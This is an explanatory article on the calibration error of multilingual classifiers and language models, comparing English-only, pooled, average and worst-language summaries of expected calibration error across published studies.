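# Average and worst-case calibration error across languages and subgroups

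## What is calibration error, and how is it summarised over many languages?

A classifier is a program that gives each input one of a fixed set of answers, such as "hateful" or "harmless" for a comment, or one to five stars for a product review. Most classifiers also assign a probability to every possible answer. The probability of the answer the model gives is its *confidence*, and a model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. Calibration error is the size of the mismatch. A model that serves many languages has a separate calibration error for each, so any single published figure depends on how the evaluators summarised those errors.

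Weather forecasts are the everyday case. Take all the days on which a forecaster gave an 80% chance of rain. If it rained on about 80% of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, ask the same of a neural network: out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. Their formal definition extends this to every level of confidence:

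$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Here $Y$ is the right answer, $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer and $\hat{P}$ is its confidence. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy and underconfident when its confidence is lower.

A mismatch between confidence and accuracy matters because people act on confidence. A moderation team might let software delete a comment only when the model's confidence is about 95%, and send everything else to a human reader. At that confidence, one deletion in twenty is a mistake if the model is right 95% of the time, but two in five are mistakes if it is right only 60% of the time, even though the team applies the same rule.

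Calibration differs from accuracy, and a well-calibrated model can still be nearly useless. Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) studied small predictors that estimate whether a language model will solve a maths problem, in *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*. They point out that a predictor that always outputs the overall success rate may be perfectly calibrated, even though it cannot distinguish easy problems from hard ones.

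### From bins to one number

Nobody can check the definition directly. Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two test examples share exactly the same value, and a single prediction is simply right or wrong: a 70% confident answer misses by 30 points if it is right and by 70 if it is wrong. The usual way round this is to sort the test examples into bins of similar confidence and to compare, bin by bin, the average confidence with the share of correct answers. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2014), in *Binary Classifier Calibration*, turned the comparison into a statistic, the expected calibration error or ECE. In the notation of Guo and colleagues it reads:

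$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $B_m$ is the set of examples in bin $m$, $|B_m|$ is the size of that set, and $n$ is the number of examples in the test set. $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in the bin, and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ is the average confidence. ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of examples in each bin.

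Suppose a classifier sorts 200 news articles into ten topics, and the evaluator uses three bins.

| Confidence bin | Examples | Average confidence | Correct answers | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Share of examples × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 33% | 20 | 30% | 8 | 40% | 10 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 |
| 33 to 67% | 80 | 55% | 40 | 50% | 5 | 0.4 × 5 = 2 |
| 67 to 100% | 100 | 90% | 78 | 78% | 12 | 0.5 × 12 = 6 |

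The last column adds up to 9, so the ECE is 9 percentage points, which many papers write as 0.09. The model is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, and both add to the ECE because the formula ignores the sign of each gap. Comparing the model's overall average confidence (70%) with its overall accuracy (63%) would give a gap of only 7 points, because the underconfidence in the lowest bin would cancel part of the overconfidence in the others.

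A reliability diagram plots each bin as a point or a bar, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The news classifier would have one point above the diagonal, at (30, 40), and two below it, at (55, 50) and (90, 78). As Guo and colleagues note, the diagram does not show how many examples each bin holds, so a large gap from the diagonal may be based on only a few examples, and a reader cannot calculate the ECE from the diagram alone.

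An ECE value depends on which probabilities are checked and how many bins are used. Naeini and colleagues worked with two-way classifiers and checked the probability of the positive class. With more than two classes, evaluators commonly check only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which catalogues 82 ways of measuring calibration, describes stricter versions that also test the probabilities of the answers the model did not choose. Paganelli and colleagues use ten bins, while other evaluators use 15 or 20, and the same predictions can give somewhat different errors with different numbers of bins. Even a perfectly calibrated model shows some ECE on a finite test set, so zero is not a realistic score.

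### One model, many languages

Developers often build a multilingual classifier by taking a model pretrained on text in many languages and fine-tuning it on labelled examples of the task in one of them. They then use it in the other languages without any labelled examples from those languages. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer.

Models are usually tuned in English. Turc, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* that labelled data is laborious to collect in every language, and popular benchmarks also encourage the use of English. For example, XNLI, a widely used test of whether one sentence follows from another, has an English training set and test sentences that human translators put into 14 other languages. But when Turc and colleagues compared source languages, German and Russian often transferred better than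 English, especially to a varied set of target languages.

Large language models have a similar problem. In *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) further trained three open models on datasets of instructions and answers, mostly in well-resourced languages, then tested them on multiple-choice questions in up to 42 languages. For Yoruba, which was not in the tuning data, the points on the reliability diagram moved right after tuning but did not rise, which means the models had become more confident without becoming more accurate.

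An evaluation of this kind ends with a list, one ECE per language. Write $\mathrm{ECE}(l)$ for the error on the test examples in language $l$. There are four common ways to reduce the list, or the data behind it, to one figure:

- English-only ECE is $\mathrm{ECE}(\text{English})$, and ignores the other languages.
- Pooled ECE treats the examples of all languages as one big test set and applies the formula once.
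- Average ECE is the mean of the per-language values. Each language counts equally unless the evaluator states other weights.
- Worst-language ECE is the largest per-language value among the languages tested.

Average and worst-case calibration error can differ widely, as a hypothetical example shows. Model A has an ECE of 2 points in nine languages, including English, and 42 points in a tenth. Model B has an ECE of 7 points in every language.

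| | English-only ECE | Average ECE | Worst-language ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | (9 × 2 + 42) / 10 = 6 | 42 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Model A has a lower error than Model B in English and on average, but its maximum error is 35 points higher. None of its ten languages has the average error of 6. Most of its users encounter an error of 2, which hardly anyone would notice. In the tenth language, if both models are overconfident throughout, an average confidence of 90% would correspond to an accuracy of 48% for Model A and 83% for Model B.

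The average also depends on choices that authors do not always state. *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) reports the English error, the average and the maximum, and leaves English out of the average. Leaving English out makes Model A's average 58/9, or about 6.4. The weights given to the languages matter more. If the tenth language carries a share $w$ of the total weight, Model A's average is $2 + 40w$, which exceeds Model B's 7 when $w$ is greater than one eighth.

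The table has no column for pooled ECE because the ten per-language values do not determine it. Pooled ECE also depends on which bins the errors fall in and on their direction, since overconfidence in one language can offset underconfidence in another. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) reports a real evaluation of a family of classifiers for 27 European languages. The largest classifier has a pooled ECE of 1.6 points but a per-language ECE of up to 6.7. Imam attributes the higher figure largely to the mix of tasks in each language's test data, so it does not reflect language alone. Errors can also cancel across groups other than languages. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, a study of tissue images from several medical centres, computes calibration separately on each held-out part of its data and then averages the results, to keep opposite errors from hiding each other.

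The open model LLaMA3 is a real example similar to Model A. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on exam-style questions that human translators had put into 14 languages besides English. Its ECE was 4.6 points in English, 22.2 on average over all fifteen languages and 41.9 in Chinese, the worst. Leaving English out raises the average by about a point. Unlike Model A, LLaMA3 was also poorly calibrated in most of its other languages, so a reader who saw only the average would have some warning. The results also show why ECE should be reported alongside accuracy. Yoruba had the second-lowest ECE of the fifteen, 8.2 points, but the model answered only 27% of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing among the four options would give 25%.

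All four summaries also apply to other kinds of groups, such as age bands, hospitals or types of customer. The largest ECE over such groups is the worst-group ECE. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) calls it MaxECE. It computes the binned error within each subgroup, normalises it by the subgroup's size so that small groups count as much as large ones, and takes the largest result. Subgroups in that paper may overlap, whereas a test example normally belongs to one language.

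### The worst language is not the worst bin

An older statistic has a confusingly similar name. Alongside ECE, Naeini and colleagues defined the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any one confidence bin of a single dataset. They restated both measures in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, the 2015 conference paper, and Guo and colleagues recommended the maximum for high-risk uses in which confidence has to be reliable at every level:

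$$\max_{m \in \{1,\dots,M\}} \bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The news classifier has a maximum calibration error of 12 points, which is the gap in its top bin, and an ECE of 9 points. The two measures can differ by much more. Naeini and colleagues measured an ECE of 28 points and a maximum error of 52 points for a simple classifier on simulated data.

Worst-language ECE averages over the bins within each language, then takes the maximum over languages. The maximum over bins does not involve languages. Because an average cannot exceed its largest term, Model A must have at least one bin with a gap of 42 points or more in its tenth language. However, a large gap in one bin does not imply a large ECE. If five of 2,500 English examples fall into a bin with a gap of 60 points, they add 0.12 points to the English ECE but set the maximum over bins at 60. Lane warns that this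 maximum is very sensitive to the placement of bin edges, especially on small test sets.

Papers usually shorten maximum calibration error to MCE, but the abbreviation has other meanings. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) it stands for marginal calibration error, a kind of average that combines the squared errors in the probabilities of every class. Lane's review uses MCE for both the maximum over bins and a per-class error of this sort. In *MCGrad* (2025), which deals with calibration inside many groups at once, MCE means multicalibration error. Like worst-group ECE, it takes a maximum over groups, but it first divides each group's error by a normalising term, so the result measures the strength of the statistical evidence for miscalibration and is not in percentage points. An MCE of 5 could therefore mean a small gap in one confidence bin or strong evidence that the model is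 miscalibrated for some group.

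## How far does the worst language lie from the average in published results?

In most published comparisons, the worst language has 1.1 to 1.6 times the average calibration error of the non-English languages. In a few results, the gap is much larger. One is from the 2022 study by Ahuja and colleagues, which compares the English, average and worst-language ECE.

They tested two models pretrained on text in about a hundred languages: mBERT, Google's multilingual version of its BERT model, and XLM-R, a larger model from Facebook. They measured zero-shot transfer from English on four tasks:

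- XNLI: the test of whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers (15 languages, 2,500 test examples in each).
- XCOPA: pick which of two statements is the cause or effect of a third (nine languages besides English, 400 examples each).
- MARC: predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text (six languages, 5,000 examples each).
- PAWS-X: decide whether two similar-looking sentences mean the same (seven languages, 2,000 examples each).

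All the results use ten confidence bins. Except on XCOPA, the training settings were chosen by accuracy on English, which is all a developer with only English labels could use. The last column below gives the worst-language ECE divided by the average.

| Task | Model | English ECE | Average ECE without English | Worst-language ECE | Worst ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 7.32 | 13.34 | 19.07 (Swahili) | 1.4 |
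| XNLI | mBERT | 5.44 | 12.34 | 45.15 (Thai) | 3.7 |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 14.54 | 20.07 | 29.33 (Swahili) | 1.5 |
| XCOPA | mBERT | 23.40 | 23.51 | 29.02 (Swahili) | 1.2 |
| MARC | XLM-R | 7.15 | 9.65 | 13.45 (Chinese) | 1.4 |
| MARC | mBERT | 9.38 | 11.11 | 17.33 (Japanese) | 1.6 |
| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 1.93 | 4.28 | 5.88 (Japanese) | 1.4 |
| PAWS-X | mBERT | 3.57 | 10.32 | 15.65 (Korean) | 1.5 |

Except for mBERT on XNLI, the worst language's calibration error exceeds the average by 1.6 to 9.3 points. The average therefore gives a rough idea of the maximum, but the English error does not, because the worst language has anywhere from 1.2 to 8.3 times the English error. Ahuja and colleagues put the increase over English at two to five times, which fits most of their rows but not the smallest or largest ratio.

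The smallest increase was for mBERT on XCOPA, where ECE was almost the same in English as in other languages because the model was already badly calibrated in English. Outside English, it picked the right statement 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

### The Thai result

On XNLI, mBERT had an ECE of 5.44 in English and 12.34 on average across languages. In Thai it was 45.15, more than three times the average. A model that guessed at random among XNLI's three answers with an average confidence of 78% would have about the same ECE.

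The average covers 14 languages, so the mean of the other 13 follows from the published figures:

$$\frac{14 \times 12.34 - 45.15}{13} \approx 9.8$$

Thai's calibration error is 4.6 times the mean of the other 13 languages. Including Thai raises the published average 2.5 points above that mean, but the average is still nearly 33 points below Thai's error.

Ahuja and colleagues offer no explanation, but their other results rule out a few simple ones. They had cut the XNLI training set to 40,000 examples to save computing time, but Thai was still among the languages with high errors when they trained on all 392,000. Thai is also not hard to calibrate in general, since XLM-R's ECE in Thai on the same task was at most 19.07, its maximum across languages. XCOPA also includes Thai, but mBERT did worst in Swahili on that task.

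### Question answering

Thai was again mBERT's worst language in a later study, though by a much smaller margin. In *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five models on 87,600 English questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. They tested the models on XQuAD, a set of 1,190 such questions translated from English into 11 other languages. The task has no fixed list of answers, so they took each model's 20 highest-scoring candidates (ten for LLaMA2) and rescaled the scores to add up to 1. They used the top candidate's rescaled score as the model's confidence, and counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference exactly.

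The averages and ratios here follow from the per-language results that Yang and colleagues published.

| Model | English ECE | Average ECE without English | Worst-language ECE | Worst ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 5.2 | 15.5 | 23.2 (Thai) | 1.5 |
| XLM-R | 5.7 | 11.6 | 15.5 (Arabic) | 1.3 |
| mT5 | 10.9 | 23.8 | 28.9 (Greek) | 1.2 |
| mBART | 9.1 | 26.7 | 33.8 (Greek) | 1.3 |
| LLaMA2 | 5.7 | 13.8 | 18.6 (Hindi) | 1.4 |

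Thai was XLM-R's best-calibrated language outside English, with an ECE of 6.75. It made up 2.99% of XLM-R's pretraining data but only 0.34% of mBERT's, so a shortage of Thai text may partly explain mBERT's ECE of 45 on Thai. It cannot be the full explanation, because mBERT's pretraining data contained even less Hindi (0.19%) and Swahili (0.07%), which are also in XNLI, and its ECE was nowhere near 45 on either. The cause of the high Thai error remains unknown.

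mBART's result for Greek has a more obvious cause. Its pretraining data contained no Greek, and it answered only 7% of the Greek questions correctly.

Averaged over the models, ECE was 7.32 in English and 18 in the other languages, an increase of 145%. The error rate rose from about 33% to 56%, an increase of about 70%. A developer who assumed that ECE grows in proportion to the error rate would therefore underestimate the calibration error in the other languages. In percentage points, however, the error rate rose more than ECE (23 versus 11), and the relative rise in ECE looks large partly because ECE was low in English.

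Averaging over models can also hide the highest errors. The highest averaged ECE is 21.3, for Hindi, but Hindi was the worst language for only one of the five models, LLaMA2. mBART's ECE in Greek was 33.8.

The English figure was even less informative on MLQA, another question-answering test, which covers seven languages. LLaMA2 had an ECE of 1.96 in English, an average of 19.6 across the other languages, and 24.7 in Arabic, its worst language. For all five models, the ECE in the worst language was within 1.3 times the non-English average, so that average would have been a fair guide to the worst case, while the English result would have been misleading.

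### Large language models

LLaMA2 is an early example of the type of model that now dominates the field, which answers questions from a prompt, often without task-specific fine-tuning. The broadest set of measurements for such models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who first posted their study in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. They tested eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two benchmarks. MMMLU consists of the translated exam questions on which LLaMA3 did badly in Chinese, and Belebele is a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants.

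Each prompt contained eight worked examples in the language of the question. The model's confidence was the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen option. The MMMLU evaluation used 1,000 questions per language. The results given here are for two models of about the same size, Meta's LLaMA3 and Aya, which Cohere built specifically for multilingual use.

| Language | LLaMA3 ECE | LLaMA3 accuracy (%) | Aya ECE | Aya accuracy (%) |
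|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 41.9 | 23.1 | 17.1 | 52.2 |
| Arabic | 33.1 | 38.2 | 28.4 | 45.2 |
| Korean | 30.9 | 42.5 | 32.1 | 45.0 |
| Japanese | 28.4 | 43.0 | 16.3 | 46.7 |
| Hindi | 28.3 | 39.9 | 30.2 | 42.3 |
| German | 25.8 | 44.4 | 26.5 | 53.0 |
| Bengali | 24.9 | 35.2 | 29.0 | 31.3 |
| Swahili | 23.8 | 32.2 | 32.0 | 31.3 |
| Italian | 21.2 | 51.8 | 26.7 | 52.7 |
| Indonesian | 19.7 | 45.0 | 27.9 | 51.2 |
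| Spanish | 18.2 | 52.0 | 28.2 | 51.1 |
| French | 13.9 | 51.3 | 23.8 | 53.4 |
| Portuguese | 10.5 | 50.4 | 27.3 | 53.5 |
| Yoruba | 8.2 | 27.4 | 30.1 | 26.4 |
| English | 4.6 | 61.2 | 20.7 | 57.4 |

Outside English, LLaMA3 has a lower published average ECE than Aya, 23.1 against 26.8 (the average of LLaMA3's rows is 23.5), and a lower ECE in 11 of the 14 languages. But its worst-language ECE is 41.9 and Aya's is 32.1, so a developer who ranked the models by their worst language would pick Aya.

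That reversal depends heavily on Chinese, where LLaMA3 scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which makes its ECE there hard to interpret. Without Chinese, LLaMA3's maximum ECE is 33.1, in Arabic. Aya's maximum would still be lower, but only by one point, which is a poor reason to prefer it.

The two models also err in opposite directions. LLaMA3 was underconfident overall outside English, where it was right 41.2% of the time with an average confidence of 34.5%. In Japanese, those figures were 43% and 24%. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. On a separate set of MMMLU questions, it was right 48.8% of the time with an average confidence of 76.9%. Software that acted only on confident answers would unnecessarily send many of LLaMA3's correct Japanese answers to a human, and it would accept many of Aya's wrong answers.

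LLaMA3 was underconfident on average outside English, but not in every confidence bin. In Bengali, its average confidence (34.6%) almost equalled its accuracy (35.2%), yet its ECE was 24.9. Overconfidence in some bins must have offset underconfidence in others.

The next table covers all eight families on MMMLU. Zhou and colleagues published per-language results for six of them and advise against interpreting calibration where accuracy is no better than chance. The last column therefore includes only languages where the model scored above 25%.

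| Family | English ECE | Average ECE without English | Difference | Worst-language ECE | Worst with accuracy above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.61 | 23.12 | 18.51 | 41.94 (Chinese) | 33.06 (Arabic) |
| DeepSeek | 9.10 | 26.21 | 17.11 | 49.09 (Korean) | 32.74 (Arabic) |
| Mistral | 23.92 | 34.24 | 10.32 | 49.70 (Bengali) | 30.81 (Swahili) |
| Phi | 20.48 | 27.05 | 6.57 | 46.69 (Japanese) | 34.13 (Bengali) |
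| Aya | 20.66 | 26.77 | 6.11 | 32.07 (Korean) | 32.07 (Korean) |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.77 | 21.22 | 5.45 | 46.99 (Yoruba) | 30.12 (Swahili) |
| Qwen3 | 12.09 | 13.65 | 1.56 | not published | not published |
| Olmo3 | 28.65 | 27.24 | −1.41 | not published | not published |

Seven of the eight model families were better calibrated in English than in other languages. Olmo3 was the exception, because its English calibration was poor too. When Zhou and colleagues resampled the questions to see how much the figures might vary, the ranges for English and the other languages did not overlap in LLaMA3, Aya, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek.

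In the last column, the worst usable languages of the six families with published details all have an ECE between 30 and 34 points, although English ECE in these families ranges from 4.6 to 23.9. At least on this benchmark, families with better calibration in English did not have a lower maximum. The 25% cut-off is crude, since a model can score 26% by luck. The averages also still include languages below the cut-off. Seven of Mistral's 14 non-English languages are below it, so its average of 34.2 is as doubtful as its maximum.

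Belebele covers many more languages, so there are more chances of a very bad one. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.0 in English and averaged 10.9 over all 122 variants, with 400 questions in each. The maximum was 72.5, in Burmese, where the model got fewer than 1% of the questions right. It failed similarly in Georgian, Khmer and Armenian.

Among the variants with accuracy above 25%, the highest ECE was 30.6, in one of the two Chinese test sets, which is 2.8 times the average. LLaMA3 answered 76.5% of the questions in that set correctly, so poor calibration in Chinese also occurs outside the benchmark on which its accuracy fell below chance.

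The larger version of LLaMA, with 70 billion parameters, had a higher average ECE on MMMLU (23.5) than the 8-billion-parameter version (22.4). Zhou and colleagues do not report the larger model's ECE for each language, so its highest ECE in any language is unknown. Even 70 billion parameters is small compared with the strongest models of 2026, and none of these values is an estimate of those models' calibration error.

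### Can anyone predict which languages will be worst?

If developers could predict which languages were likely to have the worst calibration, they could test only those. Ahuja and colleagues looked for predictors by comparing each language's ECE with three properties, including the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text in that language and the similarity of its grammar to that of English, according to a database of linguistic features.

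They also measured sub-word overlap. Models split text into short fragments, and languages that share many fragments with English may benefit more from English training. If $V_{en}$ is the set of fragments that occur in English Wikipedia and $V_l$ the set for language $l$, leaving out the rare ones, the overlap is

$$\frac{|V_{en} \cap V_l|}{|V_{en} \cup V_l|}$$

For example, if English has 30,000 fragments, another language has 20,000, and they share 10,000, there are 40,000 different fragments in all and the overlap is 0.25.

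The table gives each property's correlation with ECE. A value of −1 would mean that ECE falls in a straight line as the property increases, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

| Task | XLM-R: data | XLM-R: grammar | XLM-R: overlap | mBERT: data | mBERT: grammar | mBERT: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | −0.80 | −0.88 | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.38 | −0.41 |
| XNLI without Thai | – | – | – | −0.86 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
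| XCOPA | −0.85 | −0.73 | −0.62 | −0.14 | −0.22 | 0.07 |
| MARC | −0.41 | −0.46 | −0.27 | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.86 |
| PAWS-X | −0.48 | −0.93 | −0.92 | −0.91 | −0.91 | −0.98 |

Most of the correlations are strong, and grammar is the most consistent predictor for XLM-R. But some are based on very few languages (seven for PAWS-X and six for MARC), so one or two unusual languages could change the result a lot.

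Thai is an example of this for mBERT on XNLI. All three correlations are around −0.4 with Thai included and between −0.78 and −0.88 without it. The three properties predict the errors of the other languages well but not the error for Thai, which is the largest, so they are a poor guide to the worst case.

Yang and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in question answering. The correlation between ECE and grammatical distance from English ranged from 0.56 for XLM-R to 0.77 for mT5. It is positive here because they measured distance rather than similarity. Pretraining data correlated less strongly with ECE (−0.31 to −0.72), and grammatical distance was also the better predictor in a significance test.

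The correlation with grammatical distance doesn't show that grammar causes the errors. Yang and colleagues tried several other distances on four of the models, including one based on each language's inventory of speech sounds. Its correlations with ECE were between 0.63 and 0.75, and for XLM-R it correlated more strongly than grammatical distance did, even though a model that reads text has no access to speech sounds. All of these distances are probably rough proxies for how different a language is from English overall.

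Closeness to English and the amount of pretraining data can fail to predict which languages are poorly calibrated. On MLQA, Spanish was the worst-calibrated language for mBERT, XLM-R and mBART, even though it is close to English and well represented in pretraining data. On XQuAD, Spanish was mBERT's best-calibrated language after English.

In *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022) tested mBERT and two sizes of XLM-R on six tasks in seven languages besides English. They found that calibration error was generally lower in languages similar to English. They took their measure of similarity from research on how people learn languages, but did not calculate a correlation because linguists have no agreed way to quantify the distance between two languages. Calibration error also tended to be higher for harder tasks and smaller training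 sets.

The evidence on whether larger models are better calibrated is mixed. Jiang and colleagues found that the larger XLM-R was usually better calibrated than the smaller. Yang and colleagues found that the average ECE of XLM-R on XQuAD was 12.4 for the smaller version and 21.6 for the larger, while the ECE of mT5 on MLQA fell from 33.8 to 27.4 as its size increased.

Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.59 between LLaMA3's Brier score on Belebele in each language and that language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). It rises when the model is poorly calibrated, but also when the model's confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, so the correlation does not show that ECE is higher in low-resource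 languages.

Some of LLaMA3's lowest ECEs were in languages where its accuracy was also low. In Lao, it had an ECE of 2.1 and an accuracy of 32.5%, compared with 13.4 and 86.8% in German. As with Yoruba on MMMLU, a model can have a low ECE when its confidence and accuracy are both low.

On MMMLU the averages by group differ between models:

| Group of languages (English excluded) | LLaMA3 average ECE | Aya average ECE |
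|---|---|---|
| High-resource | 23.8 | 24.7 |
| Low-resource | 23.0 | 29.6 |
| Latin script | 17.7 | 27.8 |
| Other scripts | 31.2 | 25.5 |

LLaMA3's calibration error depends a good deal on a language's script and hardly at all on how much text is available. Aya's calibration is worse in low-resource languages, and script has a small effect in the opposite direction. Chinese is LLaMA3's worst language and Aya's second best. A list of risky languages made for one model would be of little use for the other.

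Pretraining on more languages may narrow the gap. Qwen2.5, which its developers trained on 29 languages, had an average ECE on non-English languages 5.45 points above its English ECE. For Qwen3, trained on 119 languages, the difference was 1.56 points. Zhou and colleagues see this as evidence that language coverage matters. The result is suggestive, but Qwen3 also had twice as much training data, and the comparison includes only two models.

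Another experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that poor calibration comes more from the transfer from English than from the languages themselves. They fine-tuned versions of BERT pretrained on German, Arabic or Chinese alone, using translated questions. On XQuAD, these models had ECEs of 4.7, 11.3 and 6.9, compared with 12.6, 18.5 and 17.8 for mBERT. The Chinese model was better calibrated than mBERT even though it was less accurate, at 37% against 47%. Both the pretraining and the language of the fine-tuning examples differed, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

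### The maximum depends on how confidence is measured

When a language model writes a free answer instead of choosing from a fixed set, the evaluator has to decide what its confidence is. Zhou and colleagues compared four options with LLaMA3:

- Token probability: the average probability of the words or word fragments in the answer (a geometric mean).
- Margin: the average lead of the most probable fragment over the runner-up.
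- P(True): the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of "True".
- Stated confidence: the evaluator asks the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 9.

The study used 500 questions in each of seven languages from MKQA, a set of open factual questions, and 250 problems in each of eight languages from MGSM, a set of school-level maths problems.

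| Test | Confidence measure | English ECE | Average ECE without English | Worst-language ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MKQA | Token probability | 13.5 | 33.9 | 45.3 (Japanese) |
| MKQA | Margin | 10.6 | 34.8 | 47.7 (Japanese) |
| MKQA | P(True) | 19.2 | 31.7 | 42.4 (Japanese) |
| MKQA | Stated confidence | 26.9 | 41.1 | 55.7 (Japanese) |
| MGSM | Token probability | 18.9 | 42.9 | 73.3 (Bengali) |
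| MGSM | Margin | 15.9 | 41.1 | 70.7 (Bengali) |
| MGSM | P(True) | 11.0 | 12.6 | 17.1 (Japanese) |
| MGSM | Stated confidence | 12.8 | 23.8 | 30.4 (Bengali) |

The four measures agree on the worst language and roughly on its error for the factual questions, but they disagree for the maths problems. LLaMA3 solved 14% of the Bengali problems, and its worst-language ECE was 73.3 by token probability but 17.1 by P(True) for the same set of answers. Bengali was slightly better calibrated than average by P(True).

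Multiple-choice tests have a milder version of the same problem. When the probability of the option letter was used as confidence, LLaMA3's average ECE was 18.5 points higher in other languages than in English. English was also better calibrated under two other scoring methods, which Zhou and colleagues tried on a smaller set of questions. The gap was 6.9 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answer texts, and 5.5 points when they let the model write its answer and took the probability of the letter it wrote.

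Zhou and colleagues suspect that P(True) looks so even across languages on MGSM because they asked the follow-up question in English. Yeom, Sok and colleagues tested the effect of that choice directly in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (October 2026). They separately varied the languages of the original question, the requested answer and the follow-up question. They used six languages, ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and three sets of 960 questions. Because they kept each answer fixed while they changed the language of the follow-up question, only the confidence could change.

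The language of the follow-up question changed the average ECE by up to 4 points. French gave the lowest error on all three benchmarks, and Korean or Chinese gave the highest. Confidence in individual answers could change much more. One correct answer in French had a confidence of 1.00 when the follow-up question was in English or French, but below 0.001 when the question was in Chinese or Hindi. The models and tasks differ, but an average change of 4 points is far smaller than the difference between 73.3 and 17.1 on MGSM, so the language of the follow-up question is unlikely to explain most of that difference.

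Yeom and colleagues summarise calibration mainly by average ECE, which was 27, 37 and 29 points on the three benchmarks, and by the range between languages. Neither measure gives the ECE of the worst language, and it is unclear which language that would be, since each model has 216 combinations of the three languages on each benchmark. The closest example of a badly calibrated group is a set of questions about Korean history, geography and culture. Its ECE was 6 to 12 points above the mean of the corresponding sets for the other languages, whichever languages the question and answer were in.

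Yeom and colleagues also found that an automated judge marked many wrong MMMLU answers as right, which affects accuracy and therefore ECE. By the judge's marks, the models were 3.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones, but checking the chosen option against the answer key gave a difference of 19.8 points. Some of that larger difference may come from the benchmark. Human reviewers found major defects in up to 10 of 24 sampled questions in Chinese and Hindi, mostly mistranslated or corrupted options, and in 2 of 24 in English.

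The language in which a model reasons may affect the reliability of its uncertainty estimates more than the language of the question does. *Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu et al., 2026) compares nine ways of estimating a model's uncertainty in 22 languages, to decide when the model should decline to answer. The estimates were less reliable in low-resource languages, but the gap closed when the models were told to reason in English, with the questions still in the original language. The paper concludes that the models mostly understand these languages and that the problem arises when they have to write in them.

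That result compares high-resource and low-resource languages as groups. Two groups can have the same average even if one language in either group is far worse than the rest, as Thai was for mBERT. The result is also about how useful the estimates are for deciding when not to answer. For that, a model needs to be less confident when it is wrong, but its confidence need not match its accuracy.

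## What do the average and the maximum each guarantee?

Pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the per-language ECEs, and that average is never higher than the worst-language ECE. This holds for any classifier if the average weights each language by its share of the examples and every calculation uses the same confidence bins. The worst-language ECE is therefore an upper bound on the pooled ECE after release for any mix of the tested languages, while the average is an upper bound only for the mix that its weights describe.

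### Why pooling can hide errors

The proof takes a few lines. Let $w_l$ be the share of all inputs that are in language $l$, which is that language's share of the traffic. Within language $l$, let $q_{lm}$ be the share of examples that fall in bin $m$, and let $g_{lm}$ be the accuracy minus the average confidence in that bin. The gap $g_{lm}$ keeps its sign: it is positive where the model is underconfident and negative where it is overconfident. In this notation

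$$\mathrm{ECE}(l) = \sum_m q_{lm}\,|g_{lm}|$$

Pooling adds up the languages inside each bin before it takes the absolute value. So

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_m \Bigl|\sum_l w_l\, q_{lm}\, g_{lm}\Bigr| \;\le\; \sum_m \sum_l w_l\, q_{lm}\, |g_{lm}| \;=\; \sum_l w_l\,\mathrm{ECE}(l) \;\le\; \max_l \mathrm{ECE}(l)$$

The first step uses the triangle inequality, by which the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. The last step holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term.

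The first inequality requires bins with fixed edges, such as ten bins of equal width. Some evaluators instead choose the edges so that each bin holds the same number of examples, which makes the edges differ between one language and the pooled data. Errors that cancel inside a language's own bins may then land in separate bins after pooling, so the inequality can fail.

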